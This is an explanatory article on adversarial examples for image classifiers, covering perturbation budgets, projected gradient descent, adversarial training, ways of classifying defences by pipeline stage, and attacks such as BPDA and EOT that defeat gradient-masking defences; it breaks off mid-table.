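# Defences against adversarial examples, classified by the stage of the pipeline they protect

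## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it although its true class has not changed. Typically, an attacker changes the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts that a person can hardly see, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly misclassifies the altered copy. Such attacks on linear spam filters go back to 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the discovery of adversarial examples for deep neural networks. It found that an image changed almost imperceptibly to mislead one network could also mislead a second network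 trained on different data.

Some defences change how the model learns. Many others leave training alone and add a step between the raw input and the output that cleans up the image, rounds its pixel values, deletes parts of it at random, or adds noise inside the network. Most proposed defences have failed soon after publication. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute much of this to the difficulty of testing defences properly.

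### The definition and the budget

A classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If y is the true class of x, then x′ is an adversarial example for x when

arg maxᵢ f(x′)ᵢ ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where x′ must itself be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Nothing in the formula checks that x′ still shows what x showed. Researchers simply pick a budget so small that the true class should survive any change inside it.

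The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use. The l0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Take a grey image of four pixels with brightnesses 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.40, and alter it in two ways:

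| Change | New image | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel brighter by 0.40 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.03 | 0.23, 0.53, 0.93, 0.43 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

An l-infinity budget of 0.05 allows a faint brightening of the whole image but not a single bright spot, while an l0 budget of one pixel allows the spot but not the overall brightening. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

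Three image collections recur in this literature. Their usual budgets are conventions:

| Dataset | Content | Usual budgets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in grey, 10 classes | l-infinity 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour pictures, 10 classes | l-infinity 8/255; l2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | larger photographs, 1,000 classes | l-infinity 4/255 |

A standard digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight brightness levels up or down. Older papers write the same budget as 8 or 0.031. MNIST allows a far larger budget because its pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out. A budget of 0.5 would be too large, since an attacker who can change every pixel by that much can turn any image uniform grey. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets are those of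 *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard set up to score models in one standard way. Most of the work uses the l-infinity norm. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on that leaderboard at the l-infinity budget of 8/255 and only 20 at the l2 budget.

Real attackers need not respect these limits. Someone disguising malware, for example, can change as much of the file as they like, provided the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats badly, but defend them as a minimum. A model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, though withstanding tiny changes doesn't show that it can withstand anything more.

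### The pipeline

A classifier passes through the following stages on its way from data to prediction:

```
training data → training → trained network f

raw input x → input processing g → layer 1 → … → layer n → output
```

The upper line runs once, before anyone uses the model, and the lower line runs for every input. In an undefended system, g returns its input unchanged. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) used JPEG compression and several other image transformations as g, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). Usually g(x) stays close to x because the network must still recognise the picture.

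The attacker's budget limits changes to x, before g is applied. To defeat the defended classifier, an attacker needs some x′ within ε of x for which f(g(x′)) is wrong. Showing that g removes one perturbation does not prove that no such x′ exists, because the attacker can look for another perturbation that g does not remove.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way of looking is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means adjusting its weights so that a loss, a number measuring how wrong the prediction is, goes down. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input so that the loss goes up. It relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each input value the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. For an l-infinity budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,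 write one step as

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

Every input value moves by the step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The projection Π then pulls back any value that is more than ε from its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the original input and repeats this update tens or hundreds of times.

Suppose a classifier has two features and a score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6, and predicts class A when s is positive and class B otherwise. The input (0.60, 0.50) belongs to class A and has score 1.8 − 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.20, so the prediction is right. The attacker starts from this input, with a budget of ε = 0.05 per feature and a step size of α = 0.03. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient at this point is about (−1.35, +0.90). Its signs are (−1, +1), so the step lowers the first feature by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03.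 The new point (0.57, 0.53) is within the budget, so the projection doesn't change it. Its score is 0.05, so the prediction is still A. A second step would lead to (0.54, 0.56), which is 0.06 away from the start in each feature. The projection moves this point back to (0.55, 0.55), where the score is −0.05 and the prediction changes to B.

For a linear classifier this search is exact. A change within ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the sign step achieves that maximum. With ε = 0.03 the largest possible drop would be 0.15, less than the starting score of 0.20, so this input would have no adversarial example. This argument is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction on a given input.

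The same sum shows why images are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the possible shift in the score grows with the number of input values, even if each value changes only slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the weights average 0.01 in magnitude, changing each value by up to 8/255 can move a linear score by about 0.96. In the group's test, a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a single sign step with ε = 0.25.

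In a deep network, the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, so PGD can get stuck. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that PGD does about as well as any gradient-based attack can. This holds only where the gradients are informative. If a defence removes the gradients or makes them misleading (obfuscated gradients), PGD fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

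### Adversarial training, the baseline

Adversarial training, the method against which researchers compare most other defences, also relies on PGD. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with a few steps of PGD, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single gradient step per image, but at larger budgets this gave no resistance to PGD. The multi-step version needs several extra passes through the network for every update, but it has held up against attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from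 one conference and got around seven wholly or partly. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original report. Later models trained in this way score considerably higher.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the system's architecture, weights and defence. In Athalye and colleagues' threat model, if the defence draws random numbers for each input, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn.

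"Grey-box" has no single meaning. Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attacker with partial knowledge, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights. Guo and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an attacker who has the network and its weights but is unaware of the defence. Such an attacker computes perturbations against f alone and then submits the perturbed inputs to f(g(x)). This narrower definition is the useful one for defences that add steps to a trained network.

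A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals. The attacker can query the system and adjust the input based on its scores or only its final labels; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can compute adversarial examples on a surrogate model without querying the target, as in the transfer attacks of *Defense That Attacks* (2025). These attacks rely on the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes.

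Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD at 8/255, and its accuracy depended heavily on which network supplied the gradients. Accuracy was 50.0% with gradients from the network itself, 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary images. The network scored 87.3% with no attack, so an evaluator who had tried only the last attack would have thought it nearly invulnerable.

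Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying, like a cryptographic key or a fresh random draw. The defence's algorithm does not qualify, so evaluators must test with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. By this standard, a good grey-box result is close to worthless as evidence of security, because it only shows that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it.

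### Reading the scores

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly when nobody has tampered with them. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each input within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged.

The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. Nobody can compute it for a network of realistic size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that the input is vulnerable, but a failed one may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Evaluators count those missed inputs as robust, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

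The bound can be very loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD, one that seeks the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. Measured robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, and from 31.4% to zero for another CIFAR-10 model.

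The ranking of models can depend on the attack used to test them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet models under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, both with a perturbation size of 4/255. A wide residual network is more accurate than a smaller transformer under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%).

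The share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of robustness is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy. This bound is usually far below the accuracy measured under attack. The gap was small for one MNIST model designed for certification, for which Croce and Hein measured 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack against a proven minimum of 93.32%.

Making a model robust generally lowers its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes such a loss as a common trade-off. A processing step g can also lower clean accuracy by discarding detail from every image, attacked or not.

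AutoAttack is the usual test of robustness, but it is unsuitable for many defences that add a step outside training. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from their leaderboard: those whose gradients are generally zero, as happens when a model rounds its inputs; those with randomness in the forward pass; and those that run an optimisation loop on each input. Standard attacks do badly against all three, often even though the model is no more robust, so each defence has to be scored with adaptive attacks built for it.

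## How defences are sorted by where they act

Researchers have grouped defences against adversarial examples in at least half a dozen ways, so one survey may list a defence under randomisation, another under input transformation, and a third under preprocessing. Much of the confusion comes from sorting defences both by where they act in the pipeline and by what operation they perform there.

### The main schemes

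Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, name four groups:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data.
- Manifold projection moves an input onto a learned data manifold, the set of points that normal data occupy.
- Stochasticity shuffles or randomises some inputs or hidden activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers.
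- Preprocessing quantises inputs or activations, which means rounding them to a few discrete values, or converts them to some other representation.

Only adversarial training belongs to a definite stage. The other three groups are named after operations, and Schott and colleagues allow stochasticity and preprocessing at two places. The model they propose in the same paper fits none of the four groups. It learns a separate generative model for each digit and assigns an image to the digit whose model fits it best, so it has no ordinary classifier that an added step could protect.

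*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by the stage of a model's life at which they act: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment, and inference, when the model receives inputs and returns predictions. Two stages address other attacks, with post-training defences dealing with backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) and deployment defences protecting the stored weights from tampering. Against adversarial examples, a defender can choose a more robust architecture before training, use adversarial training, or act at inference. Inference-stage defences detect and reject suspicious inputs, try to remove the perturbation before classification (purification), or add randomness to the answers to mislead an attacker who sends many queries (dynamic inference).

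Within purification, Wu and colleagues sort defences by operation instead of by where they act. Their three types all have the form f(g(x)) and act at the same place. A transformation defence computes f(T(x)), where T is a standard image operation such as JPEG compression. A reconstruction defence computes f(R(x)), where R is a model trained to restore clean images. A perturbation defence computes f(x + γ), where γ is a correction chosen separately for each input to minimise some loss.

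*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) covers only defences that run an iterative computation on each input at inference. Input purification changes the input before it reaches the classifier, while model adaptation changes the classifier's weights, internal state or activations. Of the nine defences in the case study, seven purify and two adapt. The paper lists their ingredients separately: an iterative algorithm, an auxiliary network, randomness and external data. A defence can have several of these, and three of the nine use randomness. Separating where a defence acts from what it uses makes this the tidiest of the schemes, but it is narrow because it excludes simple rounding and defences that only randomise.

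Other schemes sort defences by the strength of the evidence for them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, separate heuristic defences, which have only experiments behind them, from certified ones, which come with a proof. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still makes this distinction, dividing defences into empirical and certified. Ren and colleagues group the heuristic defences mainly into adversarial training, randomisation and denoising. Their randomisation group includes PixelDP, which adds noise inside the network to obtain a mathematical guarantee, so this grouping contradicts their split between heuristic and certified defences.

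In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues name only three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing returns the prediction that is most likely when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Formal verification checks mathematically whether a network is robust around a given input. Adversarial training acts during training and randomised smoothing acts at inference, while formal verification adds no step to the pipeline.

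ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, classifies defences from the model owner's point of view. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) separates "model enhancement" from "model-agnostic" measures, then groups each by rationale. Recent research papers often use a short list of categories. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) both list robust training, detection and purification. *Keep It Real* (2025) lists improvements to the architecture instead of detection.

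### One defence, several headings

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) comes closer than most surveys to sorting defences by where they act, with separate headings for input transformations and activation transformations. But it also has headings, such as dimensionality reduction, that name an operation. Three defences show how much the surveys' classifications differ. Defense-GAN and MagNet both use a model of normal images to clean the input. The third is the set of image transformations that Guo and colleagues tested, which includes cropping, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction (storing each pixel with fewer brightness levels).

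| Survey | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Transformations of Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | manifold projection | manifold projection | preprocessing |
| Wu and colleagues | reconstruction | reconstruction and detection | transformation |
| Ren and colleagues | denoising | denoising | randomisation |
| Huang and colleagues | input transformation | input transformation | input transformation |

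Ren and colleagues' placement of the last set is odd, because two of its transformations, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, give the same result every time. Some of the others are random, and Ren and colleagues classify the set as a whole. They put feature squeezing, another defence that reduces bit depth, under denoising. Huang and colleagues also separate the two defences, but put feature squeezing under dimensionality reduction. Both surveys therefore list bit-depth reduction under two headings, although it acts at the same stage in both defences.

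The denoiser HGD causes a different kind of disagreement. It cleans the image, but it is trained by comparing the high-level features that a classifier extracts from the cleaned image with those of the original. Ren and colleagues therefore call it feature denoising, while Wu and colleagues list it under input reconstruction. Wu and colleagues' label is better for classifying defences by where they act, because HGD uses the features only during training.

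### A grid of stage against operation

These disagreements mostly disappear if each defence gets two labels, one for its stage and one for its operation. Four stages are enough: training, the input, the activations and the output. For defences that add a step to a trained network, three operations cover most cases. A four-pixel greyscale image with brightnesses 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.40 can illustrate them.

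To project is to replace the image by the nearest member of a set M of normal images:

P(x) = arg min ‖z − x‖, over all z in M.

If M contained only uniformly grey images, the nearest one in l2 distance would have all four pixels at 0.50. Real defences use a generative model in place of M and usually find only an approximate match.

Quantising maps each value to one of a few fixed levels. Schott and colleagues use two levels for MNIST, setting values below 0.5 to 0 and the rest to 1. The example image becomes 0, 1, 1, 0.

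Randomising an input x means computing R(x, ω), where the system draws a new random value ω each time. For example, if R sets one randomly chosen pixel to 0, the input (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40) may become (0.20, 0, 0.90, 0.40) on one run and (0, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40) on the next.

The following twelve defences illustrate the range:

| Defence | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | adds noisy copies of the training images to the training set |
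| PixelDefend | alters the image to make it more probable under a model of normal images |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image by a close match from an image generator |
| MagNet | passes the image through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images |
| Feature squeezing | reduces the number of colour levels, among other simplifications |
| JPEG compression | rounds the strengths of the coarse and fine patterns that make up the image |
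| Resizing and padding | scales the image to a random size and adds a random border of zeros |
| Randomised smoothing | classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common class |
| Closed-loop control | moves each layer's activations closer to a simple model of normal activations |
| SafetyNet | rounds activations in late layers and uses the result to detect attacks |
| Stochastic activation pruning | deletes activations at random, favouring large ones for survival, and scales up the rest |
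| Boundary defence | adds noise to the class scores when the classifier is unsure |

They fit into the grid as follows:

| | Project | Quantise | Randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | | | Gaussian augmentation |
| Input | PixelDefend, Defense-GAN, MagNet | feature squeezing, JPEG compression | resizing and padding, randomised smoothing |
| Activations | closed-loop control | SafetyNet | stochastic activation pruning |
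| Output | | | boundary defence |

Adversarial training belongs in the top row but in none of the columns, because it works by searching for the most damaging perturbation. The two cells beside Gaussian augmentation are empty because defences that round or project the training images belong in the input row. Defenders usually do this to prepare the network for inputs that will get the same treatment later.

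A common example of quantisation at the output stage is a service that returns only the winning class, without the scores. This makes an attacker's search harder, but it cannot raise robust accuracy, because every input that was misclassified before still is. Nor can any other output step that always leaves the top class unchanged.

### Cases that strain the grid

Projection and quantisation overlap more than the two columns suggest. Rounding to fixed levels is mathematically a projection onto the set of images that use only those levels, and Schott and colleagues describe their two-level rule as "projecting" pixel intensities. The useful difference is that quantisation rounds each number separately, whether or not the result looks like a picture, while projection takes the whole image into account. Compression with a trained model does both, since it stores an image in a compact code and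 rebuilds a plausible picture from that code. *Keep It Real* treats compression methods that produce realistic images as close relatives of diffusion models, because both are meant to return the input to the manifold of natural images.

Diffusion purification needs two columns for another reason. Its best-known version, DiffPure, adds random noise to the input and then uses a generative model to remove the noise, ideally along with the adversarial perturbation, so it both randomises and projects. Such overlaps are now typical. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 purifiers by type and marks separately whether each is stochastic and whether it is differentiable. It marks 18 as stochastic, including all 11 diffusion methods. Defense-GAN is also among the 18 because it starts its search from random points, although its main operation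 is projection. A system of exclusive groups like that of Schott and colleagues would ignore either the randomness or the projection in nearly all of these methods.

When a defence combines several operations, an evaluator can try to find out which of them provides the robustness. Croce and colleagues fixed the random seed for some of the defences they tested, which removed the randomness but kept the optimisation. A defence that loses most of its apparent robustness when the seed is fixed belongs, for practical purposes, with the randomised defences, even if its designers classify it differently.

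Guo and colleagues' total variance minimisation combines the same two operations without a learned model. It drops a random selection of pixels, then reconstructs the image by looking for a smooth picture consistent with the remaining ones. This reconstruction is a projection onto images that satisfy a smoothness rule, and neither step quantises the image. A survey could classify the method as randomisation because of the first step or as denoising because of the second, but either label would describe only half of it.

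Projection can also take place inside the network. Closed-loop control, which Croce and colleagues class as model adaptation, compresses each layer's activations to a lower-dimensional form, expands them again, and adjusts the original activations to bring them closer to the reconstructed ones. MagNet does something similar several layers earlier. Schemes based on "input purification" don't accommodate such methods well. Wu and colleagues, for example, classify a defence that repairs vulnerable activations as input reconstruction, even though they define the inference stage as one where the defender controls only the inputs.

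Thermometer encoding quantises the input by sorting each pixel value into one of several ranges and representing the range by a string of binary digits. With ten ranges, the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image become 30,720 binary digits. A network built for the original values cannot accept them, so the defender has to build and train a new one. Huang and colleagues recognise this by giving input discretisation combined with adversarial training its own heading. In the grid, thermometer encoding belongs in the input row with a note that it also changes training.

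The grid also leaves out what the system does with the result of an operation. MagNet can classify the reconstructed image, or it can reject an input whose reconstruction is too far from the original, so Wu and colleagues list it under reconstruction and under two kinds of detection. They list PixelDefend twice because its probability model can repair an image or flag it as suspicious. Feature squeezing quantises the image, but it is usually used as a detector that compares the predictions before and after squeezing. Correction and rejection need different measures of success, since a detector can fail by rejecting honest users' inputs. A full description of a defence therefore needs a third label for its response.

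### What the stage settles

The most common argument for acting outside training is convenience. *DBLP* (2025), which presents a diffusion purifier, lists the need to retrain the entire model as a drawback of adversarial training. *Fragile by Design* (2025) points out that purification works independently of the classifier's architecture. An input step that returns an image in the original format can go in front of any existing classifier, even one whose weights are inaccessible. An output step is almost as easy to add. A step between layers requires control of the network's internal computation, but not always new weights. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, is meant for networks that are already trained.

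An input transformation can be added to an existing classifier, but the classifier may not work well with it. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), transformations strong enough to remove an adversarial perturbation have usually also reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary images. Many designers of input transformations have therefore retrained the classifier on transformed images. *Stochastic Security* compares this to adversarial training, with the defence's distortions in place of the attack. On this view, high robustness reported after such retraining comes partly from the training stage. A fair comparison would have to include the retrained classifier without the transformation, and the transformation with an ordinary classifier.

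Software for building defences reflects the same ambiguity. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, sorts defences into five modules: preprocessor, postprocessor, trainer, transformer and detector. Its preprocessor module contains PixelDefend, Defense-GAN, feature squeezing, thermometer encoding and total variance minimisation. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes two switches for every preprocessing defence, one to apply it during training and one to apply it at prediction. By default, according to the documentation page *art.defences.preprocessor*, feature squeezing runs only at prediction, Gaussian augmentation only during training, and JPEG compression at both. Users can change these settings, so the name of a defence does not show whether the classifier was trained with it.

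Some input defences are even harder to separate from their classifier. Seven of the nine that Croce and colleagues studied rely on an auxiliary network, and in three cases the designers may train that network jointly with the classifier. Two of the three are input purifiers. They act before the classifier, but someone with a finished classifier could not simply add them.

The stage at which a defence acts determines when it needs extra computation. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but only once, and the finished network runs at its normal speed. Ren and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarial training took about three days on one graphics processor for a simplified CIFAR-10 network. The winning ImageNet model in a defence competition took 52 hours on 128 processors, or about 6,700 processor-hours. A defence at inference adds computation to every prediction.

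The computation a defence adds at inference depends far more on the operation than on the stage. Rounding pixel values adds almost none. The nine defences in the study by Croce and colleagues took between 2 and 518 times as long as the classifier alone, and the input purifiers among them took between 4 and 518 times as long. At the upper end, a classifier that normally needs 10 milliseconds per image would take more than five seconds. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) states that defences at inference need less computation than those in training. For a self-driving car, which must classify images continuously and quickly, that comparison is misleading unless it includes the computation needed to run the defence. It should also include the training of any auxiliary model, even if the defender can download one already trained.

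| Stage | New training of the classifier | Main cost | Adding it to an existing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | always | once, before use | impossible without retraining |
| Input | required for new input formats; often needed to keep accuracy | every prediction, from negligible to hundreds of times the original | usually possible |
| Activations | depends on the method | every prediction | requires access to the network's internals |
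| Output | normally none | every prediction, usually small | possible wherever the defender controls the answers |

None of this shows how well a defence resists attack. Random resizing and randomised smoothing share a cell in the grid because both randomise the input. Smoothing comes with a certificate and is among the three classes of defence that Vassilev and colleagues call resilient. Random resizing did well in a competition against attackers who could not see the model, but Ren and colleagues report that an attack adapted to its randomness reduced its accuracy to zero at a budget of 8/255. The two defences differ in how much randomness they add and in whether anyone has proved what that randomness achieves. The stage might still affect how likely a defence is to resist attack, but one pair is not enough to tell.

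## Why hidden gradients look like robustness, and how evaluations correct for it

Projection, quantisation and randomisation change an image in different ways, but each can leave an attacker without a usable gradient. PGD then fails and the evaluator records high robust accuracy, although an attacker who gets a search direction some other way can still find adversarial examples.

The general term for this is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues coined "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case where the defence's design makes masking inevitable. Masking can also be a side effect of training, for example when the learned weights make the network's gradients point the wrong way.

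### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient, which correspond roughly to the three operations:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. Quantisation is the standard case. A rounding function is a staircase, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it has no slope at all.
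- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence draws new random numbers each time. This is the effect of randomisation. A gradient computed for one draw may be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. Projection by iterative search works like this. The gradient of the whole process is a product with one factor per iteration. If each of 200 iterations shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than a billionth of it remains. If each enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 200-million-fold.

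A defence can hide gradients in more than one way. Total variance minimisation is both random and non-differentiable. Stochastic activation pruning is random, and it also produced exploding gradients because it divides by numbers close to zero. A gradient can be misleading even when it exists everywhere. One detector in the same study measures how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network, but its gradient reflects only the current neighbours, which change as the input moves.

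### BPDA: replacing the backward pass

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the system to get the loss, and the backward pass multiplies together the derivatives of all the steps. For a defended classifier f(g(x)), the chain rule gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x)),

where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of the processing step g. If g rounds its input, J_g is zero and so is the product, however informative the other factor may be. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real g in the forward pass. In the backward pass it uses the derivatives of a smooth function ĝ that behaves like g:

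∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ J_ĝ(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x)), with ĝ(x) ≈ g(x).

Where g(x) ≈ x, as is usual for input processing, the attacker can take ĝ to be the identity function, whose derivative is 1, and the formula reduces to

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

The attacker processes the image, computes the gradient of the classifier alone at the processed image, and applies the resulting step to the unprocessed image.

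The two-feature classifier from the account of PGD shows the effect. Its score is s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6, and it predicts class A when s is positive and B otherwise. Suppose a defender now rounds both features to one decimal place first. The input is (0.58, 0.52), the budget is ε = 0.05 and the step size is α = 0.02. The input rounds to (0.6, 0.5), and small changes to it don't alter the rounded values. The true gradient is therefore (0, 0), and PGD started at this input never moves. With the identity approximation, the attacker uses the bare classifier's gradient at (0.6, 0.5). Its signs are (−1, +1), as before, so each step lowers the first feature and raises the second:

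| | Features | After rounding | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.20 | A |
| Step 1 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.20 | A |
| Step 2 | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.5, 0.6 | −0.30 | B |

The first step does not change the score, so an attacker who saw only the score would have no reason to continue in that direction. BPDA gives the same direction again, and the second step succeeds against the real rounding.

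Rounding makes this classifier more robust at some inputs and less robust at others. For the input (0.58, 0.52), an attacker needs to change each feature by 0.02 without rounding and by just over 0.03 with it. For (0.56, 0.46), rounding reduces the necessary change from 0.032 to just over 0.01. PGD started at either input would make that input appear robust.

Each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA usually needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. The forward pass must still use the real step. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend. The identity function can't approximate thermometer encoding, because the encoding's output has a different format from its input, so they replaced each abrupt change from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp.

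### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Against a randomised defence, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over the random draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E_r[f_r(x)] = E_r[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x).

Here r stands for the defence's random numbers, and r₁ to rₙ are n independent draws that the attacker makes from the same distribution.

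Suppose a defence randomly sets one feature of the two-feature classifier to zero, choosing each with equal probability. The gradient of the score is (3, 0) when the second feature is set to zero and (0, −2) when the first is, so each draw gives information about only one feature. The average over many independent draws approaches (1.5, −1), which has the right sign for both features. Halving the random error in this average takes four times as many draws.

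Athalye and colleagues obtained useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning by combining the gradients from ten random draws at each step. The defence's designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. The designers of random resizing and padding had attacked only a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and their attack overfitted to those patterns. They had dismissed a wider attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence by drawing new patterns at every step.

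A randomised classifier can misclassify an image on one run and classify it correctly on the next, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues also tried a strict rule, under which an attack succeeded only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. Both randomised defences still had less than 10% accuracy.

### Reparameterisation: searching where the projection has no effect

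When g contains a long optimisation loop, the attacker can avoid differentiating through it by a change of variable. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and

g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z.

The function h produces only points that g leaves unchanged, so f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)) and the calculation no longer includes the loop. For example, if g replaces every image with the nearest uniformly grey one, h(z) can be the image whose pixels all have brightness z. The attacker then adjusts the single number z, searching for a grey image that is misclassified and lies within ε of the original.

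For a defence built on an image generator G, the natural choice is h = G. Athalye and colleagues minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between closeness and misclassification. The search starts from the generated image nearest to x and needs only one pass through the generator per gradient.

The method depends on g leaving the points h(z) unchanged. A perfect projection would do so, but Defense-GAN projects by approximate search, which shifts the attacker's images slightly. This shift made the attack fail against the real defence, so the group used BPDA instead, with partial success.

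### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They took every paper that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof, together with one proposing a method for detecting attacks. Taking all such papers from one conference kept them from picking easy targets. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients:

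| Kind of gradient | Defences | What got round them |
|---|---|---|
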